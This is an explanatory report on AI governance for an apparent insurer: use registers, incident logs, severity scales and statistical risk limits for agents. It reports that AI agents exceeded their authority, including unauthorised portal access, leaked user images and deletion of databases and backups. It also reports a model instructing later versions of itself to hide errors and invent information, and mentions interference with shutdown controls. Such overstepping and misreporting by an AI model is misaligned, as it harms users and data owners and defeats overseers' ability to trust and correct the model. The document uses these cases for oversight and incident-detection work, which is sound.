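The two baselines probably differ because agencies kept adding entries after December 2024. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) gives a count of over 1,700 on 16 December 2024, while the consolidated 2024 file that Das and colleagues analysed has 2,133 entries. The higher figure is the better baseline because the 3,611 figure also comes from a consolidated file.

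The difference affects the count of high-risk uses as well as the growth rate. The December count included 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 351 in the 2024 inventory. Agencies either filed many of their riskier uses late or relabelled some they had already filed. Either way, someone who relied on the December list would have missed about a third of the uses that most needed attention.

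Agency counts also differ. Government Executive reports 56 "submitting agencies" for 2025, but Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The larger number may include agencies that certified only common commercial tools or reported no AI at all, though neither source explains the difference.

NASA accounts for over a quarter of the 2025 growth in disclosed government AI uses. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. The agency had started to include research and development uses that it hadn't reported before. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%, from 2,115 uses to 3,186. Some of that increase may also come from better reporting, so we can't tell from the inventory how quickly agencies adopted AI.

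### High-impact uses and blank answers

The 2025 inventory labels 445 uses as high-impact. Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses or stop them. For each deployed high-impact use, OMB requires agencies to report on testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review, continuing monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process, and consultation with users and the public.

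An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The insurer could copy this rule, because managers who can get a recorded exception have less reason to pretend that a high-risk use is low-risk.

Many of the safeguard answers are blank, but the share depends on which uses an analyst counts. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found no answer about testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 71%. That figure overstates noncompliance because only deployed uses had to answer. Das and colleagues counted only deployed uses and found that 102 of them, or 44.9%, had no answer about potential impacts. Those figures imply about 227 deployed uses, so the other 218 or so did not have to answer and probably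 account for most of the 318 blanks.

The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 94 of the 102 blanks, so the figure mostly reflects one department's reporting. A reader can't tell from a blank whether the department had safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required safeguard information. That share is higher partly because it includes any use with even one item missing.

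A completed field can be as uninformative as a blank one. The Department of Homeland Security was already using an AI tool to screen job applicants' résumés, but it wrote in its entry that an assessment would identify the potential impacts later. In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards with the same sentence about following its governance practices.

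Some agencies have since updated their records. Das and colleagues cite news reports that Veterans Affairs completed its answers for most uses after the April deadline and moved the others into categories that don't require answers. Homeland Security retired four uses in July 2026. OMB's consolidated file doesn't distinguish answers an agency still owes from those it no longer has to give.

### What the auditors found

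GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies' inventories and found that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and it still lists those recommendations as open. But its published progress notes date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the inventories today.

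The 2026 audit of the IRS is more recent and detailed. In June 2025 the agency's internal inventory had 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. A system for spotting possible insider threats, which the IRS began in November 2022, wasn't listed until June 2025. Several tools that help investigators build criminal cases were missing.

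Some of these faults arose because the team that ran the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. Other officials knew about the inventory but didn't realise it covered AI from contractors. Criminal investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list with restricted access. The insurer could do the same for its fraud checks.

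The IRS has corrected part of this. It began adding two entries for ID.me, and in February 2026 it published a policy explaining how the rules apply to contractors and sensitive uses. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and the criminal investigators planned to submit seven more uses. But in May 2025, purchasing staff had no plans to search the agency's existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

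According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, and its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Officials told GAO they couldn't determine why the earlier inventories were never published, because the staff responsible had changed and left little documentation.

A register can also help agencies avoid duplicating work. The IRS audit found that two business units had separately built AI to look for problems in the same tax form. Officials in one of them said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other system sooner.

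### Laws and standards outside the federal government

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for a way to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that organisations can seek certification against, is less direct. Its controls cover documenting the data, tools and people behind AI systems and assessing the systems' impacts, which would be hard to do without a list of the systems.

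The EU's AI Act requires providers to register most of the systems on its high-risk list in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them. The list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. A private insurer would have to register such a system if it built one itself, but the supplier would generally register a purchased one. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The insurer still needs its own register, because the letters agent could send medical details to a stranger even if it falls outside the EU list.

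### Testing the register

A register becomes outdated when systems change and nobody updates the entries. The insurer can test for this by drawing 60 software credentials at random and tracing each one to a register entry or to a program that someone has confirmed contains no AI. If 5% of credentials had no match, a sample of 60 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If all 60 have a match, that is therefore good evidence that the unmatched share is below 5%. The test can't find a chatbot on somebody's phone, because the insurer never issued it a credential.

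The insurer should also choose entries at random and check that each system still runs with the model and permissions on record. That check requires the old versions of an entry. In the federal inventory, Das and colleagues had to match uses between editions largely by title and description, partly because 704 of the 2025 entries had no ID. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the patient data behind a system that scores patients' care needs, but the 2025 entry left those fields blank, with no sign that the system had changed. If the insurer's register saves a dated version at each edit, earlier answers remain available even when a later edit leaves a field blank.

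Labels can also be wrong because they determine how much work the owner has to do. Das and colleagues traced 272 federal uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and found that 44 were no longer labelled high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of those 44 straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of the 28. The Justice Department had to explain 32 entries that it presumed high-impact but decided were not, and it used the same sentence for all of them.

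This doesn't prove that anyone chose a label to avoid the safeguards, because the definition changed between the two years and some uses may have been miscategorized before. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier federal policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision at all, so the insurer should probably use that question instead.

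To test its risk labels, the insurer could hide them on 20 entries and ask someone in another department to classify those uses. If that person often picks a higher risk class than the owners did, the owners are probably being lenient. Anyone who lowers a risk class should record the old class, the evidence for the change, and whether the system or the definition changed.

People may also mistake a long register for control over the systems in it. The IRS's inventory grew more than twelvefold in three years, partly because staff found old systems, and nearly half of its entries still had faults. An insurer can better test its control by giving its claims department an hour to list every use that shares database connection DB-2, name the person who can stop each one, and switch one off as a drill. If the list takes two weeks, the insurer will have to halt every agent the next time a letter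 goes to the wrong person.

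## Recording incidents and near misses

When a letter goes to the wrong person, the insurer needs a record that will be usable months later, after the staff involved have moved on and the supplier has replaced the model. An entry such as "Agent sent wrong letter, now fixed" is enough to count the incident, but it doesn't help judge whether it could happen again.

### What to write down

These are two invented records for the letters agent from May, when a clerk still approved every letter:

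| Field | Incident LOG-031 | Near miss LOG-034 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | CL-014, settlement letters | CL-014, settlement letters |
| Event | A letter promised a claimant €4,200, but the insurer had agreed to pay €2,400 | A draft to one claimant contained another claimant's diagnosis |
| Model version | B | B |
| Permission in force | May send a letter once a clerk approves it | May send a letter once a clerk approves it |
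| Happened | 6 May | 19 May |
| Found | 15 May, when the claimant phoned about the smaller payment | 19 May, when the clerk read the draft |
| Actual severity | 2 | 0 |
| Worst plausible severity | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Staff sent a corrected letter on 18 May | Staff could not have taken the diagnosis back |
| Cause | The agent copied an early estimate from the claim file, and the clerk did not compare it with the final figure | Unknown; the IT team suspects database connection DB-2 |
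| Remedy | The template now takes the amount from the payment record | A second clerk reads every letter that mentions a medical condition until the IT team finds the cause |
| Exposure | 40,000 letters under version B, to 23 May | 40,000 letters under version B, to 23 May |

Each log entry should include the permission listed in the register on the day of the event, because the register will change. Reviewers need this to interpret a mistake. A wrong amount in a letter is evidence only about the agent if it was sending letters alone, but it is also evidence about the clerk's checking if a clerk was approving every letter.

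Records also need separate fields for the date an event happened and the date it was found. LOG-031 went unnoticed for seven working days, during which the agent sent about 5,600 more letters. If the fault had affected all of them, nobody would have known until that phone call.

The cause is usually the hardest field to fill in. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into the system, its context (such as hostile instructions hidden in a document) and the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). IDC's *When AI Escapes the Sandbox* (2026), a consultancy article, recommends that companies plan in advance how to tell a model's own behaviour from manipulated prompts, software defects and outside attacks. For the near miss, investigators would need the claim files the agent read, its instructions, the draft and a record of each tool it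 used. The IT team should save these before anyone restarts the agent, since a restart may erase some of them.

It also helps to record whether a safeguard existed and whether it worked, as Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* does for publicly disclosed events. The clerk's check failed in LOG-031 and worked in LOG-034. If the insurer logged only incidents, it would see only the check's failures and might conclude that the check was useless.

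Clerks correct small mistakes in drafts all day, and they would soon stop logging them if each one needed a form. The insurer could ask for a full record only when the uncorrected letter would have caused real harm, and have the software count the other corrections.

### A severity scale

The severity scores in those records come from a five-point scale based on how much harm occurred and whether staff could undo it:

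| Level | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm | A clerk stops a letter before it goes out |
| 1 | Inconvenience only | A letter arrives a day late |
| 2 | Limited harm that staff can put right | A letter states the wrong amount |
| 3 | Harm to a few people that staff cannot fully undo | A stranger receives a claimant's diagnosis |
| 4 | Irreversible harm to many people, or the loss of a service they depend on | An agent publishes thousands of medical files |

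Some real cases are easy to place. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes about four hours in which users had trouble uploading files. With no reported harm beyond inconvenience, this incident belongs at level 1. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task at a rental management software company. The company lost a large amount of data, and the resulting 30-hour outage also disrupted its customers' work, so the incident belongs at level 4.

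In other cases, the level depends on who was affected. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that several developers said a model had deleted their files and databases without authorisation. This might be level 2 for a developer with a good backup, but it would be level 3 for one without.

The insurer scores the worst plausible harm as well as the actual harm because the outcome of an event often depends on luck. LOG-034 harmed nobody, but only one clerk's attention kept a diagnosis from reaching a stranger, so it deserves more investigation than LOG-031. To stop reviewers from scoring everything as a potential disaster, the insurer could require them to explain in a sentence how the harm would have happened if one more safeguard had failed.

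### Official definitions and reporting duties

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* in 2024. The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

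LOG-034 would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. So would a credential that lets the letters agent delete claims, even if the agent has never used it. The insurer's definition of an incident is wider in one respect, because it includes cases where an agent acts outside its permission without doing harm, which the OECD would count as a hazard at most.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* more narrowly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wrong amount that staff correct would not qualify, but a diagnosis sent to a stranger might, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

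The Act will generally give the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the July amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so this duty hardly applies yet. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days.

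Those two duties fall on companies such as OpenAI. The insurer's current duties come mainly from laws that don't mention AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require it to report major IT incidents and send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of one.

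Both deadlines start when the insurer becomes aware of the event. If nobody notices a misdirected diagnosis for six months, the 72 hours do not start during that time, so an organisation that rarely looks for problems will have few deadlines to meet.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose the insurer's motor and home claims teams each send 20,000 letters. The motor team logs ten with wrong amounts and the home team logs none. A second clerk rereads the motor team's letters after they go out and spots about 80% of the errors, so the true number is probably 12 or 13. Nobody rereads the home team's letters, and staff learn of an error only if a claimant phones. If claimants report one error in 50, the home team would have a 45% chance of an empty log even after sending 40 wrong letters (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

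A manager who compared only the counts would praise the home team and ask the motor team to explain its higher count. The motor team might reasonably respond by rereading fewer letters, so that it found fewer problems to record.

Counts are also misleading when teams do different amounts of work. If the travel team logs two wrong letters out of 1,000, its rate is 20 per 10,000. That is four times the motor team's recorded rate of 5, although the travel team's count is much lower. Two events are too few to estimate the travel team's true rate reliably, but they are a good reason to check more of its letters.

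The number of incidents an AI company publishes also depends on how thoroughly it looks for them and how much it discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents a company publishes about a model's testing, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show whose agents misbehaved more often, because Anthropic describes problems in detail in its system cards, and OpenAI later found many more cases when it searched its own logs. METR also warns that companies may have failed to report or catch much more severe incidents.

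When OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models in September 2026, it similarly warned that the reports were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). To estimate the frequency, a reader would need to know how many tasks the models had run and what share of the misbehaviour OpenAI had noticed.

### Estimating the detection rate

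The insurer could estimate how many errors its clerks catch by planting some. For example, it could add 50 drafts with wrong amounts to the clerks' queue and block them from being sent. If the clerks catch 30, they catch about 60% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If they correct those 30 but log only 18, the near-miss log contains only 36% of the planted errors.

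Planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate of how many errors clerks catch will be too high. Clerks will probably read more carefully if they know a test is under way, so the insurer should tell them that tests happen but not when. This test measures only what clerks catch before a letter goes out. To measure how well staff find incidents afterwards, the insurer could plant errors in the copies that its quality team rereads, without sending anything false to a claimant.

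Another method is to audit a random sample of letters already sent. This works well for common errors but often misses rare ones. If two letters in 10,000 state the wrong amount, an audit of 1,000 letters has an 82% chance of finding none. The insurer would need to check about 15,000 letters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A computer can check for wrong amounts. Suppose the IT team compares all 80,000 letters sent since January with the payment records and finds 16 wrong amounts, of which 8 were already in the log, so the detection rate was about 50%. The insurer should then run the comparison every night, which would raise the detection rate for wrong amounts to nearly 100%. The comparison would not find a stray diagnosis, so the insurer needs a separate detection rate for each kind of error.

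Complaints provide a third estimate. If staff confirm ten complaints about wrong amounts and find that four of the errors were in the log before the complaint arrived, the insurer's own checks had caught 40% of them. The timing matters because, if staff also log errors when people complain, every complaint will eventually have a matching record. Complaints are also a biased sample, because claimants are likely to phone at once if their letter promises too little but may not if it promises too much.

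### Late detection at OpenAI

OpenAI's review of its agents' activity shows that incidents can go unnoticed for weeks, even at a technically skilled company. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal and opened public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments.

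OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it. At the insurer, a fault that went unnoticed for 54 days could affect about 30,000 letters. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the second needs a different remedy, because somebody at OpenAI knew about the incident by 11 August. OpenAI spent the remaining month investigating, deciding or waiting.

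OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing cases like this. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones. The Medicare case would probably have counted as complex because it involved another organisation's systems.

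Earlier disclosures had been slower still. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that one of the first six reports concerned an event from October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported the incident, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*.

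Nine days after the framework came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted private images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as finding 53 instances "to date". The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated.

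OpenAI also said it couldn't notify the users, because it had stripped identifying details from the images and its privacy policy prevented it from linking them back. Removing names is normally good practice, and it presumably limited the harm here. The insurer can protect claimants' privacy and still be able to notify them by logging a claim number for each affected letter and restricting who can look up the claimant's name.

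The known total kept growing as the search continued:

- Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, gives the extent as OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September.
- OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, as Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports.
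- California sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public, according to Inc. Russia. This is an allegation, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

These figures count different things, because incidents and affected organisations don't correspond one to one. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data in early October. The rising total mostly shows how much OpenAI had missed, and it can't show whether its agents were behaving worse in September than in June.

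By 20 September OpenAI could detect at least some incidents much faster. In the training run that led to its pause, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after an agent reached an outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. The insurer's log should also record when staff stopped the fault, because a fast alert does little good if nobody has the authority to act on it.

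Mediafax also reports that OpenAI had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes took this to mean it had not reached the outside service, although its requests had gone through. An organisation can avoid that mistake by classifying an event according to whether the agent crossed a limit, not whether it got the information.

### What aviation's reporting system achieved

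Since 1976, NASA has run a reporting system that protects pilots who admit mistakes. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional breach of the rules, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before it passes a report on, so the regulator can learn about a problem such as a confusing approach to an airport without learning the pilot's identity.

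Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting. A 2001 law introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network. That increase is far too large to be explained by more incidents. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection can't explain all of the increase, but few controllers would probably have reported themselves if they had expected punishment.

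NASA's aviation safety reports are most useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to measure. They can't show how often dangerous events happen, because people choose whether to file them. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

The insurer can copy much of this. It could promise not to discipline clerks for honest mistakes they report within a set number of days, and have someone outside the claims department receive the reports. The promise should exclude deliberate harm and concealment. The insurer should also tell clerks what it changed because of their reports, since people tend to stop filling in forms that seem to achieve nothing.

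The comparison with aviation has other weaknesses. A pilot who flies too low usually finds out and has a strong personal interest in not doing it again, but the letters agent may send a wrong amount without anyone noticing. Confidentiality doesn't help people report errors they never saw, so automated checks have to detect many of the errors that pilots would report themselves in aviation.

The insurer also can't rely on the agent to report itself. According to IANS, in one of OpenAI's six cases, its GPT-5.6 Sol model used task summaries to instruct later versions of itself to hide errors or invent missing information. Immunity from punishment gives a person a reason to be candid, but there is no good reason to expect it to have the same effect on a model. An agent's account can be a useful lead, but investigators should check it against records that the agent can't edit.

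AI companies also have no equivalent of NASA, which collects confidential safety reports from pilots. OpenAI's staff can flag cases, but OpenAI decides which ones to publish and may face lawsuits over what it discloses. Granting whole companies immunity would be much harder to defend than protecting individual pilots, because a company can choose to run a risky test for profit. An independent body could still collect confidential reports without removing anyone's right to sue.

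### What public databases can add

Several organisations collect records of AI incidents from many companies. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database catalogues harm to individuals and society. The OECD's monitor labels events as incidents or hazards and uses AI to write the summaries. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only autonomous agents. At the time of ITWeb's report, it listed 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

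The insurer can use these collections to find failures it hasn't yet experienced. After reading about PocketOS, the IT team could check whether any agent has a credential that can delete both the customer database and its backups. If one does, the team can fix the permission and record the danger in the risk register without waiting for a near miss. A public case may also help the claims manager explain to the board why the insurer needs a backup that no agent can reach.

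The insurer can't use a public database to work out how often its own agents fail, because the database doesn't record how often agents ran. Thirty incidents since 2022 could be alarming among a few thousand agents but reassuring among many millions. The cases also come largely from public reports, so a dramatic failure at a famous company is much more likely to appear than a wrong settlement letter. Ezell and colleagues point out that public data often leaves out sensitive details, such as an agent's internal reasoning, that investigators need to find the cause of an incident.

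The totals depend heavily on what each collection includes. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index of publicly disclosed security incidents, has more than 7,000 entries, over 200 times as many as the Vienna database. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* puts the OECD's monitor at over 14,000 entries and the AI Incident Database at over 5,000. The 5,000 figure probably counts press reports, since the AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* lists 34 reports for one incident. Globaia attributes the rise in documented incidents to both wider use of AI and better reporting, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

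Public databases also include few failures from testing. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, lists only 2% of them as occurring before deployment. Many of the OpenAI cases happened during training or evaluation, which the public normally doesn't see. If the insurer tests its letters agent on last year's claims, it should log those failures too, label them to keep them separate from live incidents, and record how many test letters the agent wrote.

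## Setting risk tolerance from the records

The insurer can use incidents from the log and exposure from the register to estimate how often an agent fails. It needs a limit to decide whether that is too often, and somebody has to write the limit down before anyone sees the figures.

### Writing a limit that a use can breach

A usable tolerance gives a quantity, a number, a period and the name of the person who set it. The insurer's finance director might sign this one for the payments agent before its trial begins:

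> In any calendar year, wrong payments may cost no more than €100,000 and make up no more than 1 payment in 10,000. No single fault may cost more than €50,000. A wrong payment is one that goes to the wrong person or differs from the agreed amount.

If the agent makes 200,000 payments a year and each wrong one costs €5,000, the first two limits are equivalent, because 20 wrong payments would cost €100,000. The single-event limit guards against a large loss from one incident in a year with few other losses.

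For the letters agent, a yearly limit of €100,000 would allow 2,000 faulty letters at €50 each. The insurer's earlier limit of 1.5 wrong amounts per 10,000 letters allows only 30 a year. The insurer can sensibly keep both limits, because the €50 covers staff time and postage but not the trouble caused to a claimant who planned around the wrong amount.

A tolerance is also only an upper limit. The insurer's average use earns €20,000 a year, so a use that lost €90,000 would not be worth running, even though it would be within the limit.

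The finance director is better placed to set the limit than the claims manager, who wants the agent approved. Regulators increasingly expect senior people to do this. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes a proposal from Singapore's financial regulator to make boards and senior managers responsible for keeping AI within the institution's risk appetite. The regulator issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and the oversight requirements take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

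The EU's AI Act is more specific about when to set thresholds. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

The finance director should also decide how much risk of a wrong approval to accept. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes both decisions in its method for choosing which AI answers may go out without review. α is the highest acceptable error rate among those answers, and δ is the chance that the method picks a rule whose error rate exceeds α. For the payments agent, α is 1 in 10,000, and δ is 5% if the insurer uses the 95% bounds below.

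### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has acted *n* times without an incident. Its true incident rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the actions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

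*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in their series of keyhole operations, and said it works for *n* above 30. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that puts 100 low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds without heart monitors. After six months none has come to harm, but the rule puts the upper bound on the risk of harm at 3%, which is high for an event like cardiac arrest.

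The 95% means that an agent whose true rate was at or above the bound would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. For a 99% bound, the insurer would replace the 3 with 4.6.

The log also misses some incidents. If staff detect and record a share *d* of them, the chance that an action leads to a *recorded* incident is *p* × *d*, so the bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*)

Physicists make the same correction for particle detectors. In its review of statistics, the Particle Data Group (2026) gives the expected number of events as the product of how readily the process occurs, the share of events the experiment detects, and the amount of data.

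The insurer can only estimate *d*, from planted errors or audits, so it should use the low end of the estimated range. For the clerks' test with planted errors, that means using 46% instead of 60%, which raises the bound by about 30%. If nobody looks for incidents, *d* is close to zero and even a very long clean record gives no useful bound.

A supplier's claim of zero failures needs similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times. A buyer can't put either number into the formula as if it counted independent actions. A reported "0%" with no denominator might also have been rounded down.

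### The same record for letters and payments

Suppose the letters agent has just moved to a new model, version C, and the payments agent has been through a trial. Each has acted 3,000 times without a recorded incident, and each would act 200,000 times a year. Staff detect half the payment errors and half the ordinary mistakes in letters, such as a wrong deadline. The upper bound for both agents is 3/(3,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%.

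| | Letters agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on incidents a year | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of each incident | €50 | €5,000 |
| Upper bound on yearly loss | €20,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Yearly limit | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The same evidence can support different risk tolerances when the harm from a mistake differs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly advises that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor.

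The letters agent still has to meet its separate limit on wrong amounts. The nightly comparison with the payment records finds nearly all of these errors, so *d* is close to 1. The agent therefore needs about 20,000 letters without a wrong amount, which is five weeks' work.

The payments agent may be good enough, but 3,000 payments are too few to tell. To pass, it needs an upper bound on its error rate of 1 in 10,000, or 20 wrong payments a year. If half of errors are recorded, that takes 3/(0.0001 × 0.5), or 60,000 payments without a recorded incident, which is about 15 weeks at full volume. If staff compared every payment with the claim file and caught nearly all the errors, 30,000 would be enough, so spending money on these checks can halve the trial.

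Clerks can approve every payment during the trial, but the insurer has to count the wrong payments they stop, because nobody will stop such payments if the agent later works alone.

### When incidents have occurred

If the log contains incidents, the insurer replaces the 3 in the formula with a larger number. The Particle Data Group publishes these numbers for 95% upper bounds. The last column applies them to the payments agent, with half of its errors detected:

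| Recorded incidents | Number to use in place of 3 | Payments needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 94,800 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 155,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 339,200 |

The numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. In a spreadsheet, `CHISQ.INV(0.95, 2*k+2)/2` gives the number for *k* incidents. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound is better for a short record or a common failure. For *k* incidents in *n* actions, it is `BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n-k)`. After 20 actions with no incidents, it gives 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. Dividing either bound by *d* corrects it for missed incidents.

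*READY or Not* (2026) applies the binomial method to AI agents on the CliniCARE-Bench benchmark. It uses one set of cases to choose the score above which an agent's answer needs no human review, then fixes that threshold and tests it on 375 other cases. It calculates a lower bound on the success rate for the unreviewed answers. It assumes a success rate for the reviewed cases, so the accuracy of the combined figure depends on how well the reviewers actually perform.

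A failed test can mean that the agent has breached its limit or that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. The lower bounds in the same tables help to separate the two. If the log has 10 wrong payments out of 60,000, the lower bound is about 36 a year, which would cost €181,000, so the agent has almost certainly breached its limit. If the log has only 2, the best estimate is a loss of €67,000 a year, but the bounds run from €12,000 to €210,000. The insurer can't yet tell whether the agent is within its limit, so it should keep the clerks' approval and collect more evidence.

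The insurer also has to decide in advance how many times it will test the agent. Suppose it tests the agent after 60,000 payments, again at 94,800 if the agent fails, and a third time at 126,000 if it fails again. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass the first test 5% of the time, but would pass at least one of the three about 9% of the time. The insurer can keep the total below 5% by using a 98.3% bound at each test, which means starting from 4.1 instead of 3.

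### Upper bounds and best estimates

An upper bound is a poor guide to which of two options is better. Suppose the insurer knows from a million letters that its clerks make a mistake in 0.1% of the letters they write themselves, while the letters agent has an upper bound of 0.2%. Comparing these figures favours the clerks because it sets their typical performance against something close to the worst that the evidence allows for the agent. Even an agent that never made a mistake would look worse than the clerks until it had written 6,000 letters.

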